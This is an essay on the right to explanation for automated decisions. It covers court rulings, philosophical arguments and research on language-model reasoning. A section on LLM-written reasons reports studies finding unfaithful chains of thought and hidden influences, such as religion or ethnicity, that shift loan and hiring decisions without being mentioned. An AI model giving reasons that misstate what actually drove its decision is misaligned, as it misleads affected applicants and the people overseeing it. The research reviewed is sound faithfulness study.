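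In December 2019 the court added that an algorithm may not be the only basis for such a decision and must not discriminate. It also held that companies that supply algorithms to public authorities must accept the transparency that comes with public power, so they can't keep the algorithms secret on commercial grounds.

The Italian translation requirement closely fits the legal idea of a reason. For the city loan, the translation would be something like "The city lends to residents who are likely to repay, and it measures this by income, debt and credit history in the following way." A judge could then ask whether three points for each year of history is a reasonable way to measure likelihood of repayment. If the city used a neural network, it might have no rule to translate.

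In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the foundation Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. Civio had found that BOSCO refused people who were entitled to the discount. The source code is useful because the law sets the conditions for the discount, so programmers can check the code against them.

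### Two American cases about secret programs

The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a SAS program that estimates how much a teacher has improved students' test results, and used low scores as a ground for ending contracts. The teachers could see their scores but not the code or data needed to check them, and their expert could not reproduce the results. The district also admitted that it couldn't correct one teacher's score alone, because rerunning the analysis would change everyone else's.

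In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all, because the constitutional test for irrationality is very lenient. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. A feature-relevance list would not have helped much, because SAS would have had to compute it with the same secret program.

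A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to consider scores from a secret program. Eric Loomis received six years in prison from a judge who had mentioned his high COMPAS score, and he argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose workings the company kept secret. The court upheld the sentence, but held that judges who consider the score must not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other factors that independently support the sentence. It also required reports containing a score to warn judges about its limits, including the secrecy of its weights.

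The requirement of independent factors ensures that the sentence has lawful reasons, but it doesn't show that the judge actually relied on them. If the judge would have given the same sentence without the score, the score was unnecessary. Otherwise, the stated reasons omit part of the actual basis for the sentence. That omission is hard to reconcile with the idea behind Chenery, even though the stakes are usually higher in a criminal sentence than in a dispute over shares.

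### Ligue des droits humains

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the legality of an EU directive that lets authorities analyse air passengers' booking data to look for terrorists and serious criminals (Kuşkonmaz, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*). The directive requires authorities to use criteria set in advance. The court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. Rotenberg (2022) quotes the court's explanation that, because AI is opaque, it "might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program had flagged a passenger. The passenger might then be unable to challenge the match in court.

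The ban covers only systems that change without human review, but Rotenberg sees a red line for machine learning in general. The argument from opacity does apply equally to a neural network that no longer changes. Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, likewise worries that opaque systems require more and more blind trust from the people who use them and the people they decide about.

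The court did not require the authorities to show passengers the criteria straight away, because that would help criminals avoid matching them. Passengers must understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to sue. If they do sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program, and so must the passenger unless national security prevents it.

### Górski's case for justification

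Górski argues that the European right to an explanation should be read as a right to a justification. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A chemist may think of a molecule's structure in a dream but defend it with experiments. Legal realists made a similar point about judges, who may reach a result through intuition and bias and then support it with statutes.

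According to Górski, technical explanations belong to the context of discovery and serve the engineers who improve models. Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of LIME, SHAP and a similar tool, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike their usual work. Górski therefore wants a bank's customers to get the kind of reasons a judge gives.

Górski compares a credit score with expert evidence. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they aren't bound by it, and a judge can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided. A bank that buys a score should likewise have to give its own reasons. The comparison is convincing and would apply equally to the judge in Loomis.

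The legal support for Górski's reading is more mixed. The EU's data protection authorities want organisations to explain why they consider certain data pertinent, which is a request for justification. But in the same guidelines they also ask how an organisation builds a profile and uses it for the decision, which are questions about discovery. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied", in the judgment about the phone contract, also suggests that discovery matters, so a justification that left out the actual procedure would probably not be enough.

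The main danger is that a justification written after the decision can hide its real cause. The city could write that an income of 36,000 euros leaves too little for repayments after ordinary living costs. That ground might be sensible and lawful, and the applicant might accept it, even though the formula doesn't include living costs and would have approved someone with the same income and a longer credit history.

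Courts sometimes look beyond the stated reasons for a decision to the real motives. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. This weakens a reply suggested by Górski's comparison with judges. Appeal courts check whether a judge's stated reasons are lawful and support the result, and the reply is that if this is enough for a prison sentence, it should be enough for a loan. Whether people may demand more of machines than of each other is a separate philosophical question.

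Evidence of this kind is rare for human decisions but easy to get for automated ones. If the city gives an insecure job as its reason for refusing a loan, anyone with access to the program can change the job in the file and see that the score stays at 30. Writing reasons can also change a judge's mind, since judges sometimes find they can't write a convincing opinion for the result they had planned. Someone who writes the letter after the program has refused the loan can reconsider the result in this way only if they have the power to overturn it. A justification is therefore worth requiring only alongside an explanation that the applicant or a court can use to check it.

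### Explanations built from arguments

Some researchers want programs to produce legal arguments directly. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the most common pattern for these arguments, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In the city loan example, the claim is that the city should refuse the loan, and the premises are the applicant's three figures. The warrant, which links the premises to the claim, is the rule that the city refuses anyone with a score under 40. The backing is the law that authorises the rule. A qualifier states how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal lists exceptions, such as a mistake in the file. A SHAP list includes at most some of the premises and leaves out the warrant and backing.

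Programs can also represent how arguments attack each other. Suppose the applicant attacks the refusal by saying they owe only 1,000 euros. The city attacks this claim with an entry in the credit register, and the applicant attacks the entry with a receipt for a recent repayment. A program evaluates these arguments by starting with those that nobody has attacked. It therefore accepts the receipt and rejects the register entry. It then accepts the applicant's claim about the debt and rejects the argument for refusal. This structure shows the applicant which point to dispute, which a score does not.

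Formal argumentation doesn't always produce a winner. In one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a driver hits a pedestrian who crossed at a red light, and the two sides disagree about whether the driver was distracted. They decide for the pedestrian because that side has the larger set of compatible arguments. But in the standard theory, a "preferred" set is one that can defend itself against every attack and can't be enlarged without losing that ability, and the example has two of these. In one, the driver was distracted and is at fault. In the other, the driver reacted as well as possible, and neither side's main claim stands. The number of arguments in each set doesn't matter; if it did, a party could win by thinking of more arguments. Since the theory allows both outcomes, a court would still have to find out what the driver was doing.

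Other versions let a court rank the values behind the arguments. In a dispute over a refund for an unauthorised bank payment, the customer wins if the court ranks customer protection first. Prajescu and Confalonieri observe that one can see which side is favoured before considering all the arguments. The ranking largely determines the outcome, so somebody has to justify it separately.

Programmers can also represent a precedent as one rule for each side and a third that gives one of them priority, which makes explicit the commitment Schauer described. HYPO, an early system, cited a past case, let the other side distinguish it, and then replied. But the rule-based method can't determine which of two rules has priority if no past case has settled it.

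Prajescu and Confalonieri consider arguments the best form of explanation for law because people can contest them. They support this view with worked examples and leave tests in real courts to future research. The method is most promising for benefits whose conditions and exceptions are already written in a statute, because a program can apply those rules and give them as its reasons. A neural network that scores borrowers contains no such arguments. If the city attached an argument graph to one, the graph would be another justification written afterwards, and someone would still have to check it against the network.

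## Reasons written by language models

A language model can write the kind of letter Górski wants a bank to send its customers, with facts, grounds and an argument connecting them. Language models also make or draft decisions. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), about one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring, and many hiring managers use language models to grade résumés. By the standards courts apply to reasons, a letter written by a model is adequate only if it gives the ground the system actually relied on and a rule the system also follows in similar cases.

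Suppose the invented lender drops its formula, gives a language model the applicant's file, and asks for a decision with reasons. The model is a neural network that computes how likely each word is to come next, given the text so far. A program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The result might be "Refused, because a credit history of two years is too short for us to judge your reliability." The program produces the words after "because" the same way it produced "Refused", by picking likely next words. The model learned from human writing that refusals tend to come with reasons like this one. The program never checks which figures in the file made "Refused" likely.

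The stated reason may still be right, since the same network produced both parts of the sentence from the same file, but the procedure does not guarantee that it is.

### Putting someone else's decision into words

Often a credit model makes the decision, SHAP or a similar tool scores each feature's contribution, and the language model only writes the letter, turning those scores into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that fluent writing can make an unfounded reason more persuasive than the correct one.

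*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in a German credit dataset. The letter gives the estimated risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%, and names the 48-month loan period as the strongest factor against the applicant. It adds that approved applicants asked for loans of about 18 months on average, and that the applicant's credit history helped. All the values, signs and ranks match the SHAP scores. The letter gives more information than most refusal letters, but a letter like this has every weakness of the scores it is based on, such as the misleading +8 for the invented applicant's debts.

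A language model can also explain a refusal under written rules. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, including three for US food aid, public housing and student aid. One family applying for public housing had assets over the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. The reason it gave was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

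Arunkumar V tested explanations of refusals that had several reasons by checking whether any change to the facts each explanation cited could reverse the decision. Explanations from the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed in 92% to 99% of cases, and those from the 11 smallest open models passed in 23% to 70%. When four or more independent reasons applied, the commercial models' average pass rate fell to 84%. The test is generous, because an explanation passes even if it doesn't include the change that would work. Without access to the rules, Gemma-4-31B's pass rate fell from 97% to 58%, and on the housing cases from 100% to 15%.

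### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When such a model makes the decision itself, the decision depends partly on that reasoning, because the model continues from it. An explanation requested afterward can't have influenced the decision.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. In tests with risky choices, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for an explanation shifted the answers of conversational models, though GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and some other reasoning models remained stable. If a lender has a model decide without giving reasons, then reruns it with a request for reasons after someone complains, the lender may therefore get an explanation of a different decision.

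Reasoning written before a decision is more likely to be its actual basis, but it can leave things out. The model processes the whole file as it writes, so a name or a turn of phrase in the file can make favourable reasoning more likely without appearing in that reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions. Models trained to think at length did better but still weren't fully faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research suggesting that a model's private drafts may be more faithful than the text it shows, which is probably all a refused applicant would see.

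### Details that change the decision but not the reasons

Researchers look for influences that a model's stated reasons omit by changing one detail in the input, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention that detail. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), seven models reasoned about hiring, loans and university admissions and then accepted or rejected each applicant. The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. An influence counted as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

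| Detail changed in the loan application | Models with an unmentioned influence | Shift in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8, towards women |
| Command of English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8, towards proficient applicants |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 to 4.4, towards formal applications |
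| Ethnicity | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 to 6.0, towards minorities |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7, towards minority religions |

In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the ground that the debts were too high for the income, and approved the other on the ground that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. This difference could be chance, since the model answered each version only once. Over all the applications, however, such reversals favoured minority religions significantly more often than not, which is better evidence that religion affected the decisions. The shift was 3.7 points, so religion probably made no difference to most applicants, and for them the debts may have been the real ground. But an applicant whose rejection letter cites debts can't tell whether religion made a difference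 in their case.

In this test, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, had as many unmentioned influences on its loan decisions as a related model without that training.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models realistic hiring details, such as the company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups, and the models' written reasoning didn't reveal the disparity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones. It found that the direction of racial and gender bias had reversed between older and newer models, so employers can't rely on an audit of an older model to judge a newer one.

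*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits factors that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites factors that didn't. The US rules on principal reasons forbid both faults.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested something close to principal reasons. They asked models to match 100 invented clients, each described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisers, and to name the three features that mattered most. Then they changed each feature in turn and counted how often the model chose a different adviser. In 58% of responses, at least one unnamed feature had more influence than the weakest of the three named ones. That figure is an average across Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. It is probably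 somewhat too high, because with only three trials per change, the most influential of the 15 unnamed features will sometimes score above the least influential of the three named ones by chance. Still, a lender that relied on such a model's answer for its principal reasons would often leave one out.

Some stated reasons are false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short encyclopedia profiles and name what a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one of three runs, with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. The other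 two runs didn't confirm the effect. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and the profiles weren't job applications. But an employer could easily run the same test on a rejection "for lack of a driving licence".

### Counterfactuals that models write about their own decisions

A refused applicant might ask the model what would have led to approval. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such answers from seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where it changed. They then asked each model to alter a person's details so that its prediction would reverse, and fed the altered details back in.

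The prediction reversed in 97% of cases on average, but the changes were usually far larger than necessary, like telling the applicant with 30 points that an income of 200,000 euros and no debts would have been enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%, mostly because the changes were too small. No model found the smallest sufficient change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. When asked to compare distances, o3 always picked the nearest of four alternatives, so the difficulty wasn't arithmetic. The researchers also examined 30 reasoning texts by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the altered case.

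More capable models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that reversed the model's decision rose by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from general ability, but their models were all fairly large, while these started at one billion parameters. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to name its main reasons first made its edits smaller and closer to what human annotators considered important, but less likely to reverse the decision, so a lender that judged explanations by how sensible they looked would choose the less faithful method.

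### Predicting the next decision

If a letter blames a two-year credit history, a reader should be able to predict how the model will treat other people with short histories. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks included predicting people's incomes and which employees would soon leave. Five predictor models guessed each model's answer about a similar person who differed in at most two features, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

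(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on this measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs. That claim now looks slightly too strong, although the advantage of a model's own explanations is small.

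Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle didn't determine its answers. If a lender's model did this with credit histories, the lender would be explaining its decision to each applicant with a rule it didn't apply to the next.

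Explanations may help people less than they help predictor models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study was small and used an old model and general-knowledge questions, but such a rise in confidence with little improvement in accuracy is worrying for anyone deciding whether to appeal an automated decision.

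*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) suggests that prediction is hard because the reasons a language model writes don't commit it to fixed effects, such as the invented formula's three points for each year of history. In the paper's example, a clinic's AI assistant writes that a patient with chest pain could avoid urgent review if a blood test came back normal and the heart tracing looked less concerning. When asked what would happen if only the blood test changed, the assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. Both answers are sensible, but the staff still can't tell how much a normal blood test counts.

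### Testing the reasons, or fixing the rule first

A lender can test a stated reason before sending it. It changes the credit history in the file from two years to eight, runs the model many times, and compares the refusal rate with the original file's. If the rate stays the same, the lender shouldn't give credit history as the reason. The lender also has to vary what the letter leaves out, such as the applicant's name or the tone of the application. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this kind of investigation for about one to two dollars per case. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the investigating program renamed two misleading labels. Such tests only find influences that someone thinks to test. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed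 a model to be biased, their program detected 85% of the biases.

Another language model can check the letter only if it is asked the right question. In Arunkumar V's experiment, three judge models gave high marks for correctness to 84% to 89% of the explanations, but these marks barely distinguished the useful ones from the useless ones. When GPT-6 Luna was asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, it distinguished them almost perfectly.

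Taking the decision away from the language model is safer. If the decision follows written rules, a program can compute every reason for a refusal, and the model only has to put them into words. Three small models given all the reasons this way wrote explanations that passed Arunkumar V's test 95% of the time. Asking for every rule that applied also raised the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

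Some decisions require reading documents, which a formula can't do. A lender could then have the language model answer narrow questions, such as how many years of credit history the documents show, and use a published rule to combine the answers. The letter could state that rule, and the same rule would apply to the next applicant. But if a criterion is as vague as "reliable employment", an applicant's name or tone could influence whether the model considers it met, so the lender would have to test those answers too.

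## Why a person may be owed an explanation, and what kind

It costs a lender money to test every reason before sending it, and the lender may well ask why it should. The law is only part of the answer, because it covers only some decisions and legislators can change it. Several philosophers have argued that people also have a moral right to an explanation, but they start from different premises and so disagree about what the explanation should contain.

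### Informed self-advocacy

The best-known argument is in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which holds that a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. A right must protect an important, widely shared interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would. It must also impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

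The interest here is informed self-advocacy, which covers three abilities: influencing an institution's rules, planning one's life so as to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfair decisions corrected. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some institutions have authority over people who can't realistically avoid them. Their power is fair and legitimate only if those people can advocate for themselves in an informed way.
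2. People can't do this if the rules are secret or too complicated to understand.
3. Explanations protect this ability better than other information does, and at a tolerable cost.
4. Decision-makers in such institutions therefore owe people explanations.

A person may be owed an explanation whether a human or a computer made the decision. Vredenburgh begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without ever learning the charge against him.

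The claim about legitimacy is hard to dispute for criminal law, since it seems wrong to punish people who had no chance to learn the rules. The claim is less obvious for a lender with many competitors. Vredenburgh accepts that explanations tailored to the individual matter less where banks use a variety of scoring models. But if most banks consult the same credit agency, a bad score counts against the applicant at all of those banks.

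Vredenburgh has in mind a general explanation, not an account of how the computer reached one result. To influence rules or challenge decisions, people need to know the relevant rule in general terms and the main reasons for it or for applying it. To plan, they need to know the rule and some general facts about what causes people to do well under it, such as what helps borrowers repay. One advantage is that this encourages people to become better borrowers instead of just improving their scores. But the applicant with 30 points could learn all of this without finding out that repaying 5,000 euros would get them approved.

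Knowing the general rule can still be very useful. An Australian government system checked whether people had received too much in welfare benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Campaigners publicised the method, and Vredenburgh reports that people could then correct mistakes without an explanation of their own notice. Knowing the method was enough because the mistake was in the rule. Someone whose debts a clerk has typed in wrongly also needs to see their own file.

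### Kyle Behm's job applications

One objection is that people who want to challenge a decision need only evidence that something went wrong, which may be easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, which Weber and Dwoskin (2014) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Are workplace personality tests fair?*

Behm, an engineering student in Georgia, applied in 2012 for hourly jobs at seven companies, including the supermarket chain Kroger. He had done similar work before, but all seven turned him down. A Kroger employee told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, which indicated that he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry. The test had about 80 questions and asked applicants whether they agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful". Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. He hadn't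 told Kroger, and he said the disorder had never been an issue in his previous jobs.

His father, a retired lawyer, contacted the companies. Most denied doing anything wrong but suggested they could find Behm a suitable job if he took no legal action. Father and son instead filed complaints with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against job discrimination. The agency was still investigating when Weber and Dwoskin wrote. By then, Kroger had dropped many of the questions that troubled the Behms most.

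Vredenburgh points out that the red score was evidence, not an explanation, and that Behm could use it because his father was a lawyer. Most people with the same score but no lawyer in the family would probably not have complained. They wouldn't know what the employer thought the test measured, or whether the test measured it well. If the employer had been required to give its reasons for using the test, they could have disputed those reasons.

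This is persuasive, but the case supports access to experts at least as strongly as it supports explanations, since the Behms managed with very little explanation. The case also shows why an explanation may not be enough. In a lawsuit, Kronos, which administered Kroger's test, had opposed the agency's attempts to obtain the company's internal studies of whether its assessments were valid. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people need access to evidence before they go to court, because a refused loan applicant may learn that her credit history was too short and still be unable to show that the decision was wrong.

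A counterfactual would have helped Behm only partly. Huang and Grote think he would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would then have had to show that his illness caused the bad result and made little or no difference to his work. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no work record to prove this.

### Agency, trust and proper consideration

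In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) start from a more general moral right to an explanation. They argue that people have this right when they don't understand a choice that significantly affects their core deliberative agency, roughly their ability to work out and pursue what matters to them. Some automated decisions meet both conditions, so the right applies to them too. It makes no moral difference whether a person or a machine made the choice. The explanation must enable the person to understand the choice and continue to plan. A refused mortgage would probably qualify, but a refused phone contract for ten euros a month might not.

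Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust. When people agree to a company's use of their data, neither side can foresee everything an algorithm will do with it. Their consent is therefore incomplete, and they give it trusting that the company will use the data properly. Kim and Routledge argue that the company must keep assuring people that it deserves this trust, which includes giving them an accurate explanation afterwards of how it used their data.

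Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that using an automated system can violate duties of consideration. These duties require someone making an important decision about another person to base it on considerations they are entitled to use, and to have good grounds for thinking those considerations relevant. A lender that relies on a model it cannot interpret may not know which considerations it is using. The lender can therefore wrong an applicant even if the refusal happens to be correct and the applicant never asks about it. To address this concern, an explanation has to identify the considerations and show why the lender is justified in relying on them.

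Two examples from Weber and Dwoskin show how this differs from asking whether a model predicts well. Xerox found that customer-service staff with shorter commutes stayed longer, but it stopped considering commuting time because doing so could disadvantage applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Whole Foods gave up personality tests that didn't measure what the job required, after managers noticed that some people who had passed lacked basic food-preparation skills.

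### Legitimate power and reasons for one person

The philosopher Seth Lazar is more concerned with the public than with the individual applicant. According to Taylor's summary in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Lazar argues that automated decisions intensify existing power relations, and that those who authorise power should be able to determine whether it is used legitimately and with proper authority. They can't do this if decisions go unexplained, so those who exercise power through automated systems owe them explanations. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), these must give reasons sufficient for a reasonable person to determine that they are governed legitimately.

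The argument applies better to a city or a national credit agency than to a small lender, which hardly governs anyone. It also doesn't obviously require a separate explanation for every decision. Where separate explanations aren't feasible, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends publishing stable principles on what a system is for and what it will not do, sending short letters with reasons when the consequences are serious, and giving people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The paper cites research by Tom Tyler showing that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions if the authorities explain them clearly. That is a practical reason to explain, but a weak moral one, since a well-written false explanation might have the same effect.

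Huang and Grote treat justification as a question about using a model on the whole population. They cite Samuel Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) for the opposing view that a justification has to give the reasons for the particular decision. On that view, published principles would not be enough. Suppose the lender shows that its formula correctly predicts whether 19 out of 20 borrowers will repay. That is a good reason to use the formula, but the applicant may be the one in 20 it gets wrong. If respect for people requires those with power over them to justify to each person how they use that power, the lender owes this applicant a reason that concerns their own case.

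A lender that has only a score will find the demand hard to meet, because it may have no reason for the refusal beyond the general rule and the applicant's figures. On Dishaw's view, the lender would have to explain why those figures count against this particular applicant, or have someone look at the case more closely.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also care more about reasons than about mechanisms. They argue that an algorithm better serves fairness, trust and avoiding bad outcomes if it can help people understand why its decision is correct than if it is transparent. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* takes the more moderate position that people need both a justification and a description of how the system works. This seems better, since an applicant who gets only a justification can't check it.

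### The case against a right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public rules need a justification citizens can accept, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get the benefits people hope it will bring.

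This objection is strong in the loan case. If the applicant's file contains a mistake, a right to see and correct the file is enough to fix it. If the formula is unfair to young people, an auditor with thousands of cases is much more likely to discover this than any one applicant. If the lender uses a neural network that nobody understands, a right to an explanation may be worthless. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to detect an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

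Vredenburgh already saw the right to an explanation as one part of a package. People need an explanation to tell whether they should appeal, but it is useless to them if there is no appeals process. Correcting the file might not have helped Behm, for example, because his score may have been what the test was designed to produce. Huang and Grote add that the critics' alternatives neglect individual agency, because people have to wait for an auditor or regulator to act.

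Although these cases are rare, nobody can identify them in advance, so the few people whom only an explanation would help can be sure of getting one only if everyone can get one. Whether it is reasonable to offer everyone an explanation depends largely on how much work each one takes. A computer can produce a counterfactual with very little computation, so giving one to everyone in order to catch a few bad decisions seems sensible. Karlan and Kugelberg would have a much better case if each explanation took an expert an hour.

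### Whether anyone can supply the right explanation

Taylor agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that automated systems can provide the right ones. An explanation should identify a factor that made a difference, at the level of detail the person needs. Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Loan history may count because it shows responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably a less fair basis for the decision. An applicant who is told only that loan history made a difference can't tell which is true. To judge whether the decision was fair, they need to know why loan history counts.

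Taylor sees three obstacles. With a complex model, it may be impossible to identify what made the difference to a decision. An automated system doesn't have reasons in the way a person does, so asking for its reasons is misplaced. And companies would have to reveal far more about their decisions than bank managers or actuaries were ever asked to, and only a very strong case for the right could justify that burden.

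Taylor therefore recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead of the reasons for them. In 2020, a system that replaced school exams in the UK took schools' expected performance into account, and pupils from underperforming schools got lower grades. On this approach, this pattern is sufficient grounds for objection, whatever the reasons behind it.

There are reasonable replies to the first two obstacles. Huang and Grote cite work showing that counterfactuals can capture what made the difference under certain conditions. The model may have no reasons, but the lender chose to use it and can have reasons for that choice. Taylor objects that companies usually keep their reasons secret as well, but this is a weak objection to a right to explanation, since the right would oblige companies to disclose them. A bigger problem arises if a training procedure set the weights and the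 only reason anyone at the lender had for them was that they fitted past loans. The lender would then have to say so, and the applicant could argue that this reason isn't good enough.

A focus on outcomes also cannot fully replace explanations. Taylor admits it is unclear how well such a focus would protect individual autonomy. Statistics on the invented lender's refusals might show that young people are refused more often, but not what this applicant should do next or whether their own refusal was a mistake.

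### Whether lay people can use it

Even a correct explanation may be useless to the person who gets it. According to Huang and Grote, Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argued in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025) that interpreting an algorithmic explanation takes a combination of statistical literacy and knowledge of the field that ordinary people can't be expected to have. They favour a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe. Patients already rely on treatments they couldn't evaluate themselves, and Taylor cites Alex London's point that many clinical recommendations backed by strong evidence are not well explained even to doctors.

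Vredenburgh presents a similar worry as a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed one may be too hard to understand. Tailoring an explanation to each person would solve this, but it could cost decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh instead proposes giving everyone a high-level description of the rules and free access to experts who help them use it.

People in Indiana lost such help when the state automated decisions about welfare. They received notices refusing benefits for "failure to cooperate". A state senator explained that they used to be able to call a caseworker, who would tell them which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. Much of what a caseworker needs to know is about the institution, so the same knowledge helps many people. A caseworker who met several applicants like Behm might also notice a pattern that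 none of them could see alone.

Huang and Grote, the same Grote who wrote the paper with Paulo, reply that counterfactuals are much easier to understand than statistical summaries. At some point between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about what might have happened. But understanding that a larger income would have changed the decision doesn't tell someone whether the advice will still hold next year or what grounds for complaint they have. Huang and Grote accept this and also want caseworkers, who could suggest which changes to test. Their reply therefore depends mostly on these experts, who would have to be paid.

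Vredenburgh thinks that how much to spend on explanations should depend on the stakes. If a system imposes serious harms or decides on things people are entitled to, decision-makers may not use it unless people have the opportunity to understand how to meet its rules. For competitive benefits such as jobs, more abstract explanations may be enough as long as all candidates understand the rules about equally well, and a computer program could do some of the experts' work.

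A simplified description of a complex model may be wrong. Vredenburgh relies partly on simpler models that imitate the original, an approach Rudin rejects. Vredenburgh concedes that such an imitation can give people an illusion of understanding, and that sometimes the right answer is to forbid the opaque system.

### A double standard

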